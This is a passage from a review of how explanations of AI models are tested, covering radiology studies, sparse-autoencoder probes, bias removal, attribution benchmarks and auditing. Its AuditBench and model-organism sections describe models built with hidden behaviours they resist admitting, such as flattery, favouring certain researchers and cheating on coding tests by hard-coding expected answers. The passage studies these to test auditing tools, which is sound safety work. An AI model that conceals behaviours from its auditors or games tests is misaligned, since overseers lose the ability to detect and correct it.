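However, asking GPT-4 for step-by-step reasoning also changed its diagnoses. It was right on 80% of the cases with that reasoning and 75% with the bare diagnosis. This difference of one case in 20 could account for as much as 5 of the 7.2 points. Spitzer and colleagues still found an advantage for step-by-step reasoning in a regression that adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct (p = 0.016). But when they kept only the cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, the reasoning had no significant effect. They note that this second check leaves out cases where help could have mattered more.

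Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis in 30% of cases when the model gave step-by-step reasoning, and in 25% to 31% when it gave only a diagnosis. When it gave a list of five and the first item was wrong, they followed that item in 63% to 80% of cases. The paper suggests that step-by-step reasoning helps radiologists spot the model's mistakes, but it protected them better only than the list of five, and no better than a bare diagnosis.

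#### Explanations at work

Results from workplaces are mixed. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* reports that heat maps helped electronics workers find defective products and helped radiologists in a similar visual task, compared with the same kind of AI support without heat maps. This setting may favour heat maps, because an inspector can look at the highlighted spot and see whether there is a defect. DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022) ran a field experiment at a large fashion company and argue that interpretable algorithms may lower people's performance. They compared an interpretable model with an uninterpretable one, so their result doesn't isolate the effect of adding an explanation to a fixed model.

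*The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a large field experiment that tested AI recommendations with and without explanations at MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects with a social purpose. In the experiment, 72 experts and 156 other volunteers decided which of 48 real entries to a health competition should go forward. They worked without help, with a pass-or-fail recommendation from GPT-4, or with a recommendation and a written justification. Each person worked under two of these conditions, chosen at random.

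When GPT-4 recommended failing an entry on a subjective criterion, meaning one that depends on personal judgement, screeners followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often if it came with a justification. The effect was similar for experts and non-experts. Justifications made no significant difference to how often screeners followed recommendations to pass an entry or to fail it on an objective criterion.

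According to iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, a news report on later results, the AI's recommendations alone improved people's decisions. The justifications made people follow the recommendations more often but did not improve their decisions. People also became less likely to challenge the AI when it was wrong.

These justifications differ from the attributions that the fraud analysts saw. As Lane and colleagues explain, GPT-4 writes a plausible case for its recommendation, which does not necessarily describe how it reached that recommendation. The experiment therefore measures how persuasive such text is, and a faithful account of how the model works might have a different effect.

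## Tests of methods that explain the inside of language models

Some researchers study a language model's internal computation instead of the explanations it writes. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a series of layers. In each layer, every token has its own list of numbers, often thousands long, called activations.

A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's activations to predict a property of the text, such as whether a sentence is grammatical. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. Training a probe takes labelled examples, so researchers must already know which property they want to find.

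A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a second network that rewrites each list of activations, x, as a sum of a few patterns from a large collection:

x ≈ b + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + f₃v₃ + …

The v's are the patterns, b is a constant, and each f is the strength of one pattern, which is zero for most patterns at any given token. Training usually minimises

(squared difference between x and the sum) + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …),

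where the second term discourages the use of many patterns at once. Researchers call each pattern a feature, which here means something inside the model and not one of its inputs. They work out what a feature represents by reading the texts in which it is most active.

Activations cause the same trouble as real-world inputs, because there are thousands of them and many carry overlapping information. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that an autoencoder with too few features can mix correlated concepts together. Suppose a model represents two concepts, A and B, as perpendicular patterns of equal size. A occurs alone 30% of the time, both occur together 10% of the time, and neither occurs the rest of the time. If the autoencoder has only one feature and it represents exactly A, the average squared error is 0.1, because the autoencoder misses B whenever B occurs.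 The error falls to about 0.07 if the feature contains 0.3 units of B for every unit of A. Training therefore favours the mixture, and the autoencoder's output then includes some B for texts that contain only A.

Wider autoencoders mixed concepts less, but all of them still did so, even with 65,536 features. Chanin and colleagues expect this mixing in nearly every autoencoder for a language model, because these models probably represent more concepts than any autoencoder has features, and most concepts are correlated with others.

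### Autoencoder features against ordinary probes

Nobody has a list of the concepts a language model uses, so researchers can't check a sparse autoencoder's features against one directly. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) instead tests whether the features help with a practical task. If each feature matches a concept, a probe built from a few features should need fewer training examples and be less affected by wrong labels.

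The researchers collected 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one sentence follows from another. Most of the tests used the language model Gemma-2-9B and autoencoders with 16,000 to a million features. For each dataset, the researchers picked the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the two answers and trained a linear probe on them. They compared these probes with five ordinary methods, including logistic regression (a standard linear probe) and small neural networks.

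With so many autoencoders to try, one will beat the ordinary methods on some datasets by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues guard against this with a procedure they call the "quiver of arrows".

1. Train all the ordinary methods and choose the one that does best on validation data, which are examples held back for making such choices.
2. Record the AUROC of the chosen method on separate test data.
3. Add the autoencoder probes to the set, choose again, and record the new test score.
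4. Subtract the first test score from the second.

The difference can be negative. Suppose logistic regression scores 0.90 on the validation data and 0.89 on the test data, while an autoencoder probe scores 0.91 and 0.87. Adding the autoencoder probe to the options lowers the test score by 0.02, because the probe is chosen for its higher validation score. Someone choosing a method in practice is in the same position, since they have to pick one before seeing how well it works.

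With balanced data and up to 1,024 training examples, the procedure chose an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. The researchers then made the task harder in three ways.

- **Scarce data:** they used as few as two training examples.
- **Class imbalance:** the share of "yes" examples ranged from 5% to 95%.
- **Label noise:** they flipped up to half of the training labels. The validation labels were then wrong too and couldn't guide the choice, so they compared logistic regression directly with one autoencoder probe.

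The autoencoder probes brought no meaningful average gain at any setting. They weren't simply idle, since the procedure chose them for up to 40 datasets in some conditions. (The far end of the noise test is uninformative, because with half the labels flipped at random there is nothing left to learn.)

Autoencoder probes also often did worse than logistic regression when the test texts differed from the training texts. One feature seemed to represent living rooms and detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the texts into French, its AUROC dropped to 0.64 because the feature was not active on the French phrase. The label "mentions of living rooms" was therefore too broad.

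All of these tests used real text and correlated activations, but they varied data scarcity, class imbalance and label noise one at a time. So the results don't show whether autoencoders help someone who has 50 examples, few of them positive and some mislabelled.

#### How much the comparison depends on the competition

Earlier work had reported a small advantage for autoencoder probes, which Kantamneni and colleagues suspect came from comparing them with weak alternatives. In their main tests, which use only the last token's activations, an autoencoder probe beat the ordinary probes on 2.2% of datasets. When it could use each feature's highest value anywhere in the text, it won on 19.6% of a sample of 60 datasets, but the ordinary probes still used only the last token. When the comparison also included an ordinary probe that uses the whole text and learns how much weight to give each token,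 the autoencoder probe's share fell to 8.7%.

The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) points out that the positive and negative studies also select different features and train different classifiers, so their results need not contradict each other.

The features had one success. A single feature that responds to ungrammatical text disagreed with many labels in CoLA, a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Three language models judged 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority vote contradicted 25% of the labels. The feature did considerably better than logistic regression on the sentences with disputed labels, but the two were about equally accurate on the whole set. The researchers also found mislabelled sentences by inspecting where logistic regression disagreed with the labels.

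A probing test provides little evidence about faithfulness, because a probe can find information that the model never uses. A poor result also doesn't prove that the features are wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues accept that even a perfect list of the model's concepts might give a probe only a mild advantage.

### Removing a bias from a classifier

A stricter test is to act on an explanation and see whether the model changes as expected. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) did this with SHIFT, a method for removing an unwanted cue from a classifier. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies. In the training data every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender.

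1. Find the autoencoder features that most affect the classifier's answers. There were 67.
2. Have a person read the texts that activate each feature and judge whether it is relevant to the profession. Marks and colleagues judged 55 to be irrelevant.
3. Set those features to zero.
4. Optionally, train the classifier further on the same biased data.

The test set has equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The gender column gives the share of answers that match the person's gender, ideally 50%. The last column gives the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

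| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features chosen using gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons chosen using gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

SHIFT removed nearly all of the reliance on gender without balanced data. The method in the fourth row uses gender labels from the balanced set instead of human judgement and does no better, so the people reading the features evidently understood them well enough to act on them. However, they had also built the biased dataset, so they knew to look for gender.

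The bigger problem is that the task may be too easy. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports that an ordinary probe trained on the biased biographies, after deleting pronouns and titles such as "Mr", reaches 93.7% accuracy overall and 89.2% for the worst group. This matches the result of SHIFT followed by further training, and it requires no autoencoder. However, the probe used an earlier layer than SHIFT's classifier, and on the same layer it reached 86.5%. Removing only the ten features closest to the raw text, most of which presumably track single words, gave 85.6%.

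Deleting words works only if someone already knows about the cue, whereas SHIFT could in principle reveal a cue that nobody had noticed. But if SHIFT succeeded here only because it amounts to deleting gendered words, it may fail on cues that no list of words can capture, and a test on Bias in Bios can't show whether it would. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) reruns the task on three language models and roughly matches SHIFT's accuracy with fewer features and much less computing time, but the same doubt applies to its result.

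### From one experiment to a benchmark

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, turned SHIFT into an automatic score for comparing autoencoders, called spurious correlation removal:

score = (accuracy after removal − original accuracy) ÷ (accuracy with balanced training − original accuracy).

For the SHIFT row in the table, this is (88.5 − 61.9) ÷ (93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86, so SHIFT closed 86% of the gap.

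They added a second dataset, of Amazon reviews, and replaced the human reader with a language model. They also offer a faster version that picks the features with a probe trained to detect the unwanted cue. Nobody reads the features in that version, so it measures how well the autoencoder isolates gender, not whether an explanation makes sense to anyone. A related score, targeted probe perturbation, measures whether the classifiers for other categories still work after the features tied to one category are removed.

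Both scores became part of *SAEBench* (2025), a suite that also covers probing and several other tasks. Chanin (2026) audited the suite in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* and recommends against using either score. When the test removed 500 features, both scores fell as the autoencoders received more training, which would mean that an untrained autoencoder is better than a trained one. On artificial data with known features, spurious correlation removal gave higher scores to worse autoencoders when it removed many features.

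The test based on the 113 probing datasets was the most reliable in Chanin's audit. Repeating it with a different random seed changed the result by about 0.2%, compared with 23% for targeted probe perturbation with 50 features removed. Even so, it did not separate autoencoders of similar design well.

A method can get a good, repeatable score without having learned much about the model. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares ordinary autoencoders with versions in which important parts stay at their random starting values. The partly random versions did about as well at probing with a single feature and on a test of editing one fact without disturbing others. This is similar to the result on *XAI-TRIS*, where an edge detector beat most heat maps.

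### AuditBench

A developer who suspects that a model has a hidden fault usually doesn't know what to probe for. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tests whether tools help with such a search. The benchmark has 56 language models, each with one of 14 implanted behaviours that it tends not to admit to. The behaviours include flattering every user, giving only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic, and being sceptical of AI regulation when specific laws come up. The experimenters know the right answer because they implanted the behaviour, as with a watermark added to photographs.

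The investigator is a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It can always chat with the suspect model, and in most conditions it has one extra tool. At the end it makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another language model judges whether any of them is right. Each combination of tool and suspect gets 16 runs, and the score is the share of runs that succeed.

White-box tools read or change the model's activations. They include sparse autoencoders and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Black-box tools use only text. One has the model continue a raw document instead of answering a question, another has it write the user's next message, and a third supplies the first words of the model's answer. In the "scaffolded" versions of these three tools, a helper model writes many varied prompts and returns all the results.

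| Investigator's equipment | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Document continuation, scaffolded | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's message, scaffolded | 53.2% |
| Supplying the first words, scaffolded | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Changing activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

White-box tools helped with some models. On one version of the model that is sceptical of regulation, the investigator succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder's output pointed the investigator towards AI policy. With an activation oracle it succeeded in 14 runs, but with two of the scaffolded black-box tools it succeeded in 15. No white-box tool helped with the model that favours Anthropic's researchers. A scaffolded tool that has the model write the user's message succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16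 runs on two versions of that model. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which led the investigator to check how it treated them.

#### The training of the suspect

Each behaviour appears in four models. They were trained either on documents that describe the behaviour or on conversations that demonstrate it, and their resistance to admitting it is either weaker or stronger. Averaged over all tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the document-trained models with weaker resistance, and in 22.2% on the conversation-trained models with stronger resistance.

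The tools' usefulness also depended on the difficulty of the group. In the easiest group, white-box tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. Among models with stronger resistance, they lowered it by about 3.5 points. In the hardest group, 9 of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points. A benchmark with only the easiest group would have made interpretability tools look reliably helpful.

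#### Tool and investigator together

Scaffolding raised document continuation's score from about 35% to 58%, though the underlying technique stayed the same. Without scaffolding, the investigator did not use document continuation at all in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. The score therefore depends on the investigator as well as the tool. For example, if a tool finds useful evidence in 80% of runs and the investigator recognises it half the time, that evidence leads to success in 40% of runs. A tool that finds useful evidence in 50% of runs gives the same result if the investigator recognises it 80% of the time.

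Sheshadri and colleagues found clear cases where the investigator didn't use the evidence it had. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns only the answers the tests expect. The autoencoder showed active features for competitive programming, but the investigator kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. Tools can also mislead the investigator. Models altered to be more honest often confessed to faults they didn't have, which the investigator then pursued.

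A low score may reflect a weak investigator, and a more capable one might get more out of the autoencoder. The scaffolded tools also have a compute advantage, because the limit on the investigator's text doesn't count what the helper model and the suspect write.

### Do the results carry over to other models?

AuditBench did not ensure that its models showed their behaviour equally strongly, so some may have been easier to audit just because the behaviour was more obvious. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They built 61 small models with harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

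The tools' scores still varied widely with the training method, and the training method that made a quirk easiest to find differed from quirk to quirk. Activation oracles led to the right quirk 41.1% of the time on these models, but only 16.3% of the time on models that had learned the quirk by imitating another model's answers. Shuffling the order of the training data made little difference for the one quirk the researchers tested, so chance in training is an unlikely explanation for the variation. The best results generally required comparing a model with a version from before it acquired the quirk, which a real auditor may not have.

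*How to train your model organism* (2026) looks for ways to make such test models more realistic. It reports that several measures of realism correlate with how easily an auditor finds the behaviour, but it does not report a causal link. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) presents a new way to detect implanted behaviours without finding the prompts that trigger them. It leaves comparison with other auditing methods to later work.

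#### Behaviours that nobody implanted

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested three white-box tools on natural behaviours. Their system, CHIVE, searches real conversations for surprising answers, then edits the prompt and records how often the behaviour recurs. In one case, the language model Gemma-3-27B misdescribed a short program in 26 of 30 answers. The program contained a function with parameters named "max" and "min". When CHIVE renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30 answers, so the names had misled the model.

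Each experiment established whether an edit changed the behaviour, so predictions could be checked against a known answer. A strong language model read the conversation and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour, with or without a tool. The tools were sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and natural-language autoencoders, which describe activations in sentences. All three had helped in earlier tests on implanted behaviours, but here none improved the predictions for either of the two models studied, with predictors from three companies. An overnight automated search for better prompts and settings didn't help either.

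Karvonen and colleagues offer a plausible reason. Training a model on a narrow quirk leaves concepts in its activations that are unrelated to the current conversation. With a model trained to hide a secret word, for example, an auditor can look for a concept that appears nowhere in the text. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually something in the prompt, so the tools report concepts that a reader can already see, but the reader needs to know which one caused the behaviour. When an edit did change the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly named a cause in only 0.6% of cases.

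The test lets the tools read activations but not change them, because changing activations would come close to running the experiment itself. It also uses only questions that an experiment can answer without an interpretability tool. Developers have more need of these tools for questions such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected a test and didn't say so. Karvonen and colleagues regard failure on the checkable questions as a bad sign for how the tools would do on the harder ones, though some of the edits may have had effects that no tool could predict.

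## Why a failed test does not show what failed

Any test of an explanation, including a prediction about a language model, can fail because of the tool, the predictor or the question. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) is unusual in sorting its failures by cause. A language model described features inside a model, and a second model judged whether each description matched an automatically generated reference label. The researchers then read 100 descriptions that had scored zero.

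The researchers reread only the descriptions that scored zero. In 43.5% of these cases the reference label was poor, and in 11% the judge had wrongly rejected a good description. Another 18% concerned features that are active less than 0.001% of the time, which left too few examples to describe them from. Only about 27% were plain mistakes by the describing model. The researchers suggest that automatic scores may underestimate the model, but they could not have found undeserved high scores because they didn't reread the descriptions that scored well.

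A poor score for an explanation can have at least five causes.

- **The model:** it may not have learned what the tester assumes, or it may respond erratically to altered inputs.
- **The explanation method:** its rule for giving credit may misdescribe the model.
- **The settings or the code:** the method may have used too few samples, or the software may contain a bug.
- **The reference explanation or the measure:** *ExCritique* (2026), an interface for inspecting scores of AI-generated explanations, warns that one score of 0.001 is hard to interpret without knowing how the test masked the image.
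- **The question:** the test may ask for something that the method was never able to tell anyone.

### The blame problem

*The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It* (Akhavan Rahnama, 2023) uses the term "blame problem" for the uncertainty over whether a poor score is due to the explanation or to the model. In its main example, a network labels a photograph as an indigo bunting, a small blue bird. Suppose LIME gives high scores to the patches that cover the bird's body. A removal test blanks out those patches, and the network still answers "bird". LIME gets a poor score as a result, but the network may be unreliable on photographs with blanked-out patches.

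He blames the network, but the test could have failed for other reasons. The network might recognise the bird by its background, in which case LIME was wrong. Or the head might be enough without the body. The score would then be uninformative for the same reason as in ROAR, where a copy of a removed input can take its place. LIME also gets its scores by hiding patches and running the same network, so erratic answers from the network could have distorted both the explanation and the test.

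Tests that add a little noise to an input have a similar problem. If the input lies close to the boundary between two categories, the noise can change the model's output sharply. A faithful explanation should then change too, but the test penalises that change as instability.

Akhavan Rahnama finds that in nearly every kind of test, a failure may have a cause other than the explanation method. A model trained on artificial data may not have learned the answer built into that data, and people who try to predict a model's output may misunderstand the data. He argues that only tests on interpretable models avoid this problem. In logistic regression, for example, the log-odds (the logarithm of the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no") are a weighted sum of the inputs, so a tester can read off what each input adds.

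We can sometimes know what a network is using even when nobody can read the network. Zhou and colleagues labelled photographs by coin toss and added a watermark, which guaranteed that an accurate network was using the watermark. One objection to tests that replace a network's weights with random numbers is that networks can memorise even random labels. This is unconvincing because networks memorise labels through training, and a network with fresh random weights has not memorised any labels.

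The claim also overstates what interpretable models can establish, because they show only what the model does. For the earlier linear model, 3x1 + x2, with x1 = 2 and x2 = 5 and averages of 1.5 and 1, at least three references are reasonable.

| Reference | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 3 | 1 |
| Weight × value | 6 | 5 |
| Weight × distance from the average | 1.5 | 4 |

The third reverses the order of the first two. Akhavan Rahnama prefers the second, because the first gives every case the same explanation. The tester must also choose which output to explain. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) explains the log-odds, not the probability. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises a probability of 50% to 73%, but raises one of 98.2% only to 99.3%, so an input can look important in log-odds and yet barely change the probability.

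Akhavan Rahnama acknowledges some of these limits, noting that each type of model needs its own reference and that a method that explains simple models well may fail on complex ones. He adds that the choice of similarity measure can determine which explanation scores best. This is true in general, but in his numerical example all three measures favour the same explanation when one reads the distances correctly.

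### Questions that some methods cannot answer

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that some common uses of attributions can fail even if the software works perfectly, provided the attribution method has two particular properties.

- **Complete:** the scores add up to the model's output minus its average output over a chosen set of comparison inputs, called the baseline.
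- **Linear:** if the model just adds up separate functions of each input, an input's score depends only on its own function.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both. The problem is easiest to see with a single input. In this example, which uses invented numbers, three models give the probability that a lender approves a loan, and the baseline is an income of zero.

| Model | Income 0 | Income 45,000 | Income 50,000 | Income 55,000 | Score for income at 50,000 |
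|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | +20 points |
| B | 30% | 60% | 50% | 40% | +20 points |
| C | 30% | 50% | 50% | 50% | +20 points |

A complete method has to give income the same score in all three models, since 50 − 30 = 20. But a small raise would help the applicant under A, hurt them under B and have no effect under C.

The theorem extends this to many inputs. If a family of models includes curves made of a few straight pieces, as neural networks do, then for any score and any behaviour near the case in question, some model in the family has both. No rule that uses only the score can therefore beat random guessing on every model in the family. Its worst-case sensitivity and specificity add up to at most 1, the same total as a coin toss.

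Bilodeau and colleagues apply this to three tasks. The first is checking whether the output responds to small changes in an input. The second is recourse, which means telling people how to change an input to get a better outcome. The third is detecting spurious features, for example by checking whether the output depends on the pixels of a watermark.

#### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem concerns the worst case in a family of models, so it doesn't show that SHAP misleads on every model. Someone who knows more about the model, for instance that it is linear, can do much better. The theorem also covers only conclusions drawn from the scores for a single case, not from the pattern of scores over many cases. The plain gradient isn't complete, and it answers the question about small changes correctly if the changes are small enough. When inputs are correlated, conditional Shapley values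 can give credit to an input that the model ignores. They therefore aren't linear in this sense and the proof doesn't apply to them directly, but that doesn't make them any better at these tasks.

Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets to see whether ordinary networks behave like the worst case. They moved one input at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded how the output changed. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance on almost every task. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did on images. The image test put SHAP at a disadvantage because it concerned single pixels, while the software had hidden pixels in groups.

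*InstaSHAP* (2025) argues that any test of slopes is ill-posed for SHAP, because SHAP measures the height of a function relative to its average, not its slope. This is a good defence of SHAP's definition, but not of how people use it. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect. Testing that inference is fair, and a poor result counts against the inference even if every Shapley value was correct.

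#### Asking the model directly

Their alternative is to run the model on changed inputs. To find out whether ten watermark pixels matter, the tester changes them at random many times and checks whether the output ever moves by more than a set amount. Suppose each pixel can change by 5%, a change of more than 1% in the output counts, and the output can't change faster than the inputs do. About 20,000 runs are then enough to detect a dependence over 90% of the time, with no false alarms.

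The number of runs needed for a guarantee against every possible pattern of changes grows exponentially with the number of pixels. At the same rate, 20 pixels would need about 200 million runs. But checking one suspected watermark, by adding or removing the whole mark, takes only two runs per image.

### Models with known parts

Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, remove the doubt about the model while keeping real data. They train models whose output is a sum of separate parts, each of which takes only one input or a small group of inputs. The parts are smooth curves in one type, a generalised additive model (GAM), and small neural networks in the other. With both types, the researchers can see exactly how much each part added to an output.

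The methods give one score per input, but a part of the model may use two inputs, so scores and parts don't always match one to one. The researchers link each part to the scores of the inputs it uses, then compare the total score with the parts' total contribution in each linked group. Suppose a credit model adds one function of age to another function of income and debt together. A method gives age 3, income 5 and debt −1. The researchers would compare 3 with the contribution of the age part, and 5 − 1 = 4 with that of the income-and-debt part.

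This matching is a weak test when the parts overlap so much that every input falls into one group, because a method then passes as long as its scores add up to the right total. Carmichael and Scheirer therefore also report how closely the two lists match, where 1 is a perfect match. For SHAP and LIME, this value was 0.98 on Boston house prices but 0.66 on FICO, a dataset of home-equity credit applications.

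The errors below are cosine distances, which are 0 when the scores and the true contributions point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles.

| Data and model | LIME | MAPLE | SHAP | SHAPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, GAM | 0.709 | 0.652 | 0.001 | 0.111 |
| Boston, neural network | 0.182 | 0.431 | 0.001 | 0.209 |
| FICO, GAM | 0.949 | 0.962 | 0.003 | – |
| FICO, neural network | 0.193 | 0.270 | 0.001 | – |
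| MNIST, neural network | 0.253 | 0.318 | 0.049 | 0.175 |

On FICO, LIME's error fell from 0.949 to 0.193 when the type of model changed but the data and the groups of inputs stayed the same. A test on just one of the two models would have made LIME look either nearly useless or fairly good.

Carmichael and Scheirer also generated 2,000 random formulas with between 2 and 1,024 inputs. Every method's errors grew with the number of inputs, the number of interactions and the number of inputs in each interaction. The comparison between methods is less reliable, because LIME produced explanations for only 39% of the formulas and SHAP for 91%. LIME seemed to improve with more inputs because, among the large formulas, it had produced explanations only for the simpler ones.

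#### Does the reference favour SHAP?

Marginal Shapley values would have zero error on every one of these models if the software calculated them exactly. SHAP handles separate parts of a sum separately, so in the credit example its scores for income and debt add up to the income-and-debt part minus that part's average. Carmichael and Scheirer add the true average back before comparing, so the result equals the reference exactly, whatever form that part takes.

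SHAP's tiny errors are evidence that its sampling worked on these datasets, but they don't show that its definition is the best one. Its larger errors on complicated formulas must come from the calculation, for example too few samples, because interactions alone can't cause them.

LIME has the opposite problem. Suppose one part of a model is x², and x is 3, so the part adds 9. The slope there is 6. Carmichael and Scheirer convert LIME's slope into a contribution by multiplying it by the input's value, which gives 18, so LIME would be wrong by a factor of two even if it described the slope correctly. According to *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020), LIME handles each input separately when the model is a sum of one-input functions, and gives no credit to unused inputs. Its errors on such models are therefore unlikely to come from confusing one input with another. They may also come from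 LIME's settings, which Carmichael and Scheirer did not tune.

On the real datasets, SHAPR may score worse because it estimates conditional Shapley values, which measure something different from marginal ones. In the random formulas, all the inputs are independent, so the two kinds of value are equal and any extra error must come from estimating them.

### Models built for one behaviour

*XAI-Units* goes further and sets the weights of small networks by hand, so that each network has one known behaviour. In one case, an input cancels the effect of another. For example, a normal temperature reading usually lowers a patient's estimated risk, but it has no effect if the patient has just taken a fever-reducing drug. In another case, one input changes how much a second one counts, as when salary matters more in an older applicant's credit score. The table gives the average squared error on these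 networks.

| Method | Cancellation | Interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.175 | 0.000 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.055 | 0.073 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.470 | 0.128 |
| LIME | 0.179 | 0.099 |

The researchers suggest that gradient methods fail on cancellation because it switches off the units involved, so the gradient is zero and neither input gets any credit. Integrated Gradients had an error of only 0.060 on ordinary trained networks with the same task. The high error therefore depends on how the network implements the cancellation.

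The Shapley results have two further causes, both related to the order in which the benchmark adds inputs. Suppose the temperature reading would add 10 and the drug cancels it. The benchmark adds the reading first, so its reference is 10 for the reading and −10 for the drug. If the drug came first, both would get 0. Exact Shapley values average the two orders, which gives 5 and −5, so they lose points. They lose points again in the interaction test, where the benchmark uses the opposite order and adds the weight-changing input first. Even when a model is built by hand and its mechanism is known, the tester has to choose how to divide the credit.

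That choice can't explain Kernel SHAP's 0.470, because Kernel SHAP and the sampling method estimate the same values. The difference must come from how they estimate them, and the most likely cause is too few samples.

One failure in *XAI-Units* was caused by a software bug. In this test, some inputs add the same amount to the raw score of every category, so they have no effect on the final probabilities and should get no credit. On the hand-built network, DeepLIFT had an average error of 62.9, while every other method had an error of zero. The researchers found that Captum, a popular software package, applied a normalisation step in the wrong place. Correcting this reduced the error to zero. DeepLIFT's error on trained networks had been 0.002, so testing only those would not have revealed the bug.

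#### Measuring the reference on the model

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, use trained networks but control the data. They start from an earlier collection of computer-drawn birds, in which a program can remove a wing or a beak and redraw the background behind it. The reference value for a part is the model's output with the part minus its output without it. Birds with missing parts are not out of distribution, because the training images include them. The reference values describe the model even when it is often wrong, as it was on one of the three types of data.

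The three types of data are bird silhouettes, sequences that trace each silhouette's outline, and tables with three inputs. Removing an input from a table would require a replacement value, so the researchers instead lowered the input by one step, a hundredth of its range. With this change, the plain gradient scored 0.980 out of 1, Integrated Gradients 0.642, Kernel SHAP 0.601 and LIME 0.560.

This reference measures the effect of changing a feature by one small step, which is almost the definition of a gradient, so it favours the gradient much as Carmichael and Scheirer's favours SHAP. The labels in the tables come from a sum of curves that includes 0.5 sin(πx1/2) and 0.25 sin(πx2/2). If x1 is 1 and x2 is 0.2, the first term adds 0.5 and the second about 0.08. But the first curve is flat at that point, so lowering x1 by one step changes the sum by only 0.00006, while lowering x2 by one step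 changes it by 0.0037. The reference therefore ranks x2 far above x1, although x1 contributes over six times as much to the sum.

Kernel SHAP scored 0.007 on the outline sequences. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues suggest that this is because it treats up to 1,251 neighbouring points as independent inputs, or because they gave it too few comparison examples in order to save time. They could have separated these two possible causes by changing one and keeping the other fixed.

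### A worked diagnosis

Suppose a hospital's network uses 200 inputs to predict how long each patient will stay. An explanation method finds the 500 most similar past patients, fits a linear model to the network's outputs for them, and multiplies each coefficient by the input's value. The method scores 0.42 in an end-to-end test, where 1 is perfect. The numbers in this example are invented.

The tester first replaces the network with an additive one, which has gently curved parts and known contributions. The tester then replaces the records with an artificial copy that has the same correlations and noise. Each later row changes only one thing in that copy.

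| What the tester uses | Score |
|---|---|
| Original network, real records | 0.42 |
| Additive network, real records | 0.45 |
| Additive network, artificial copy | 0.44 |
| Copy without correlations | 0.86 |
| Copy without measurement noise | 0.47 |
| Copy with 20 inputs instead of 200 | 0.88 |
| Copy with 10,000 similar patients instead of 500 | 0.84 |

In the second row, the method also fails on a model with a known answer, so the original network or its approximate reference is unlikely to fully explain the failure. The third row matters because experiments on a copy are useful only if the copy reproduces the failure.

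Noise makes little difference. Removing either the correlations or most of the inputs raises the score to nearly 0.9, so the failure depends on having both. A linear model can't fit the curved parts exactly, and with 200 overlapping inputs and only 500 patients, small misfits can move a lot of credit from one input to a similar one. The last row supports this explanation. Adding patients largely solves the problem even with all the correlations and inputs in place, so the main cause is a setting of the test.

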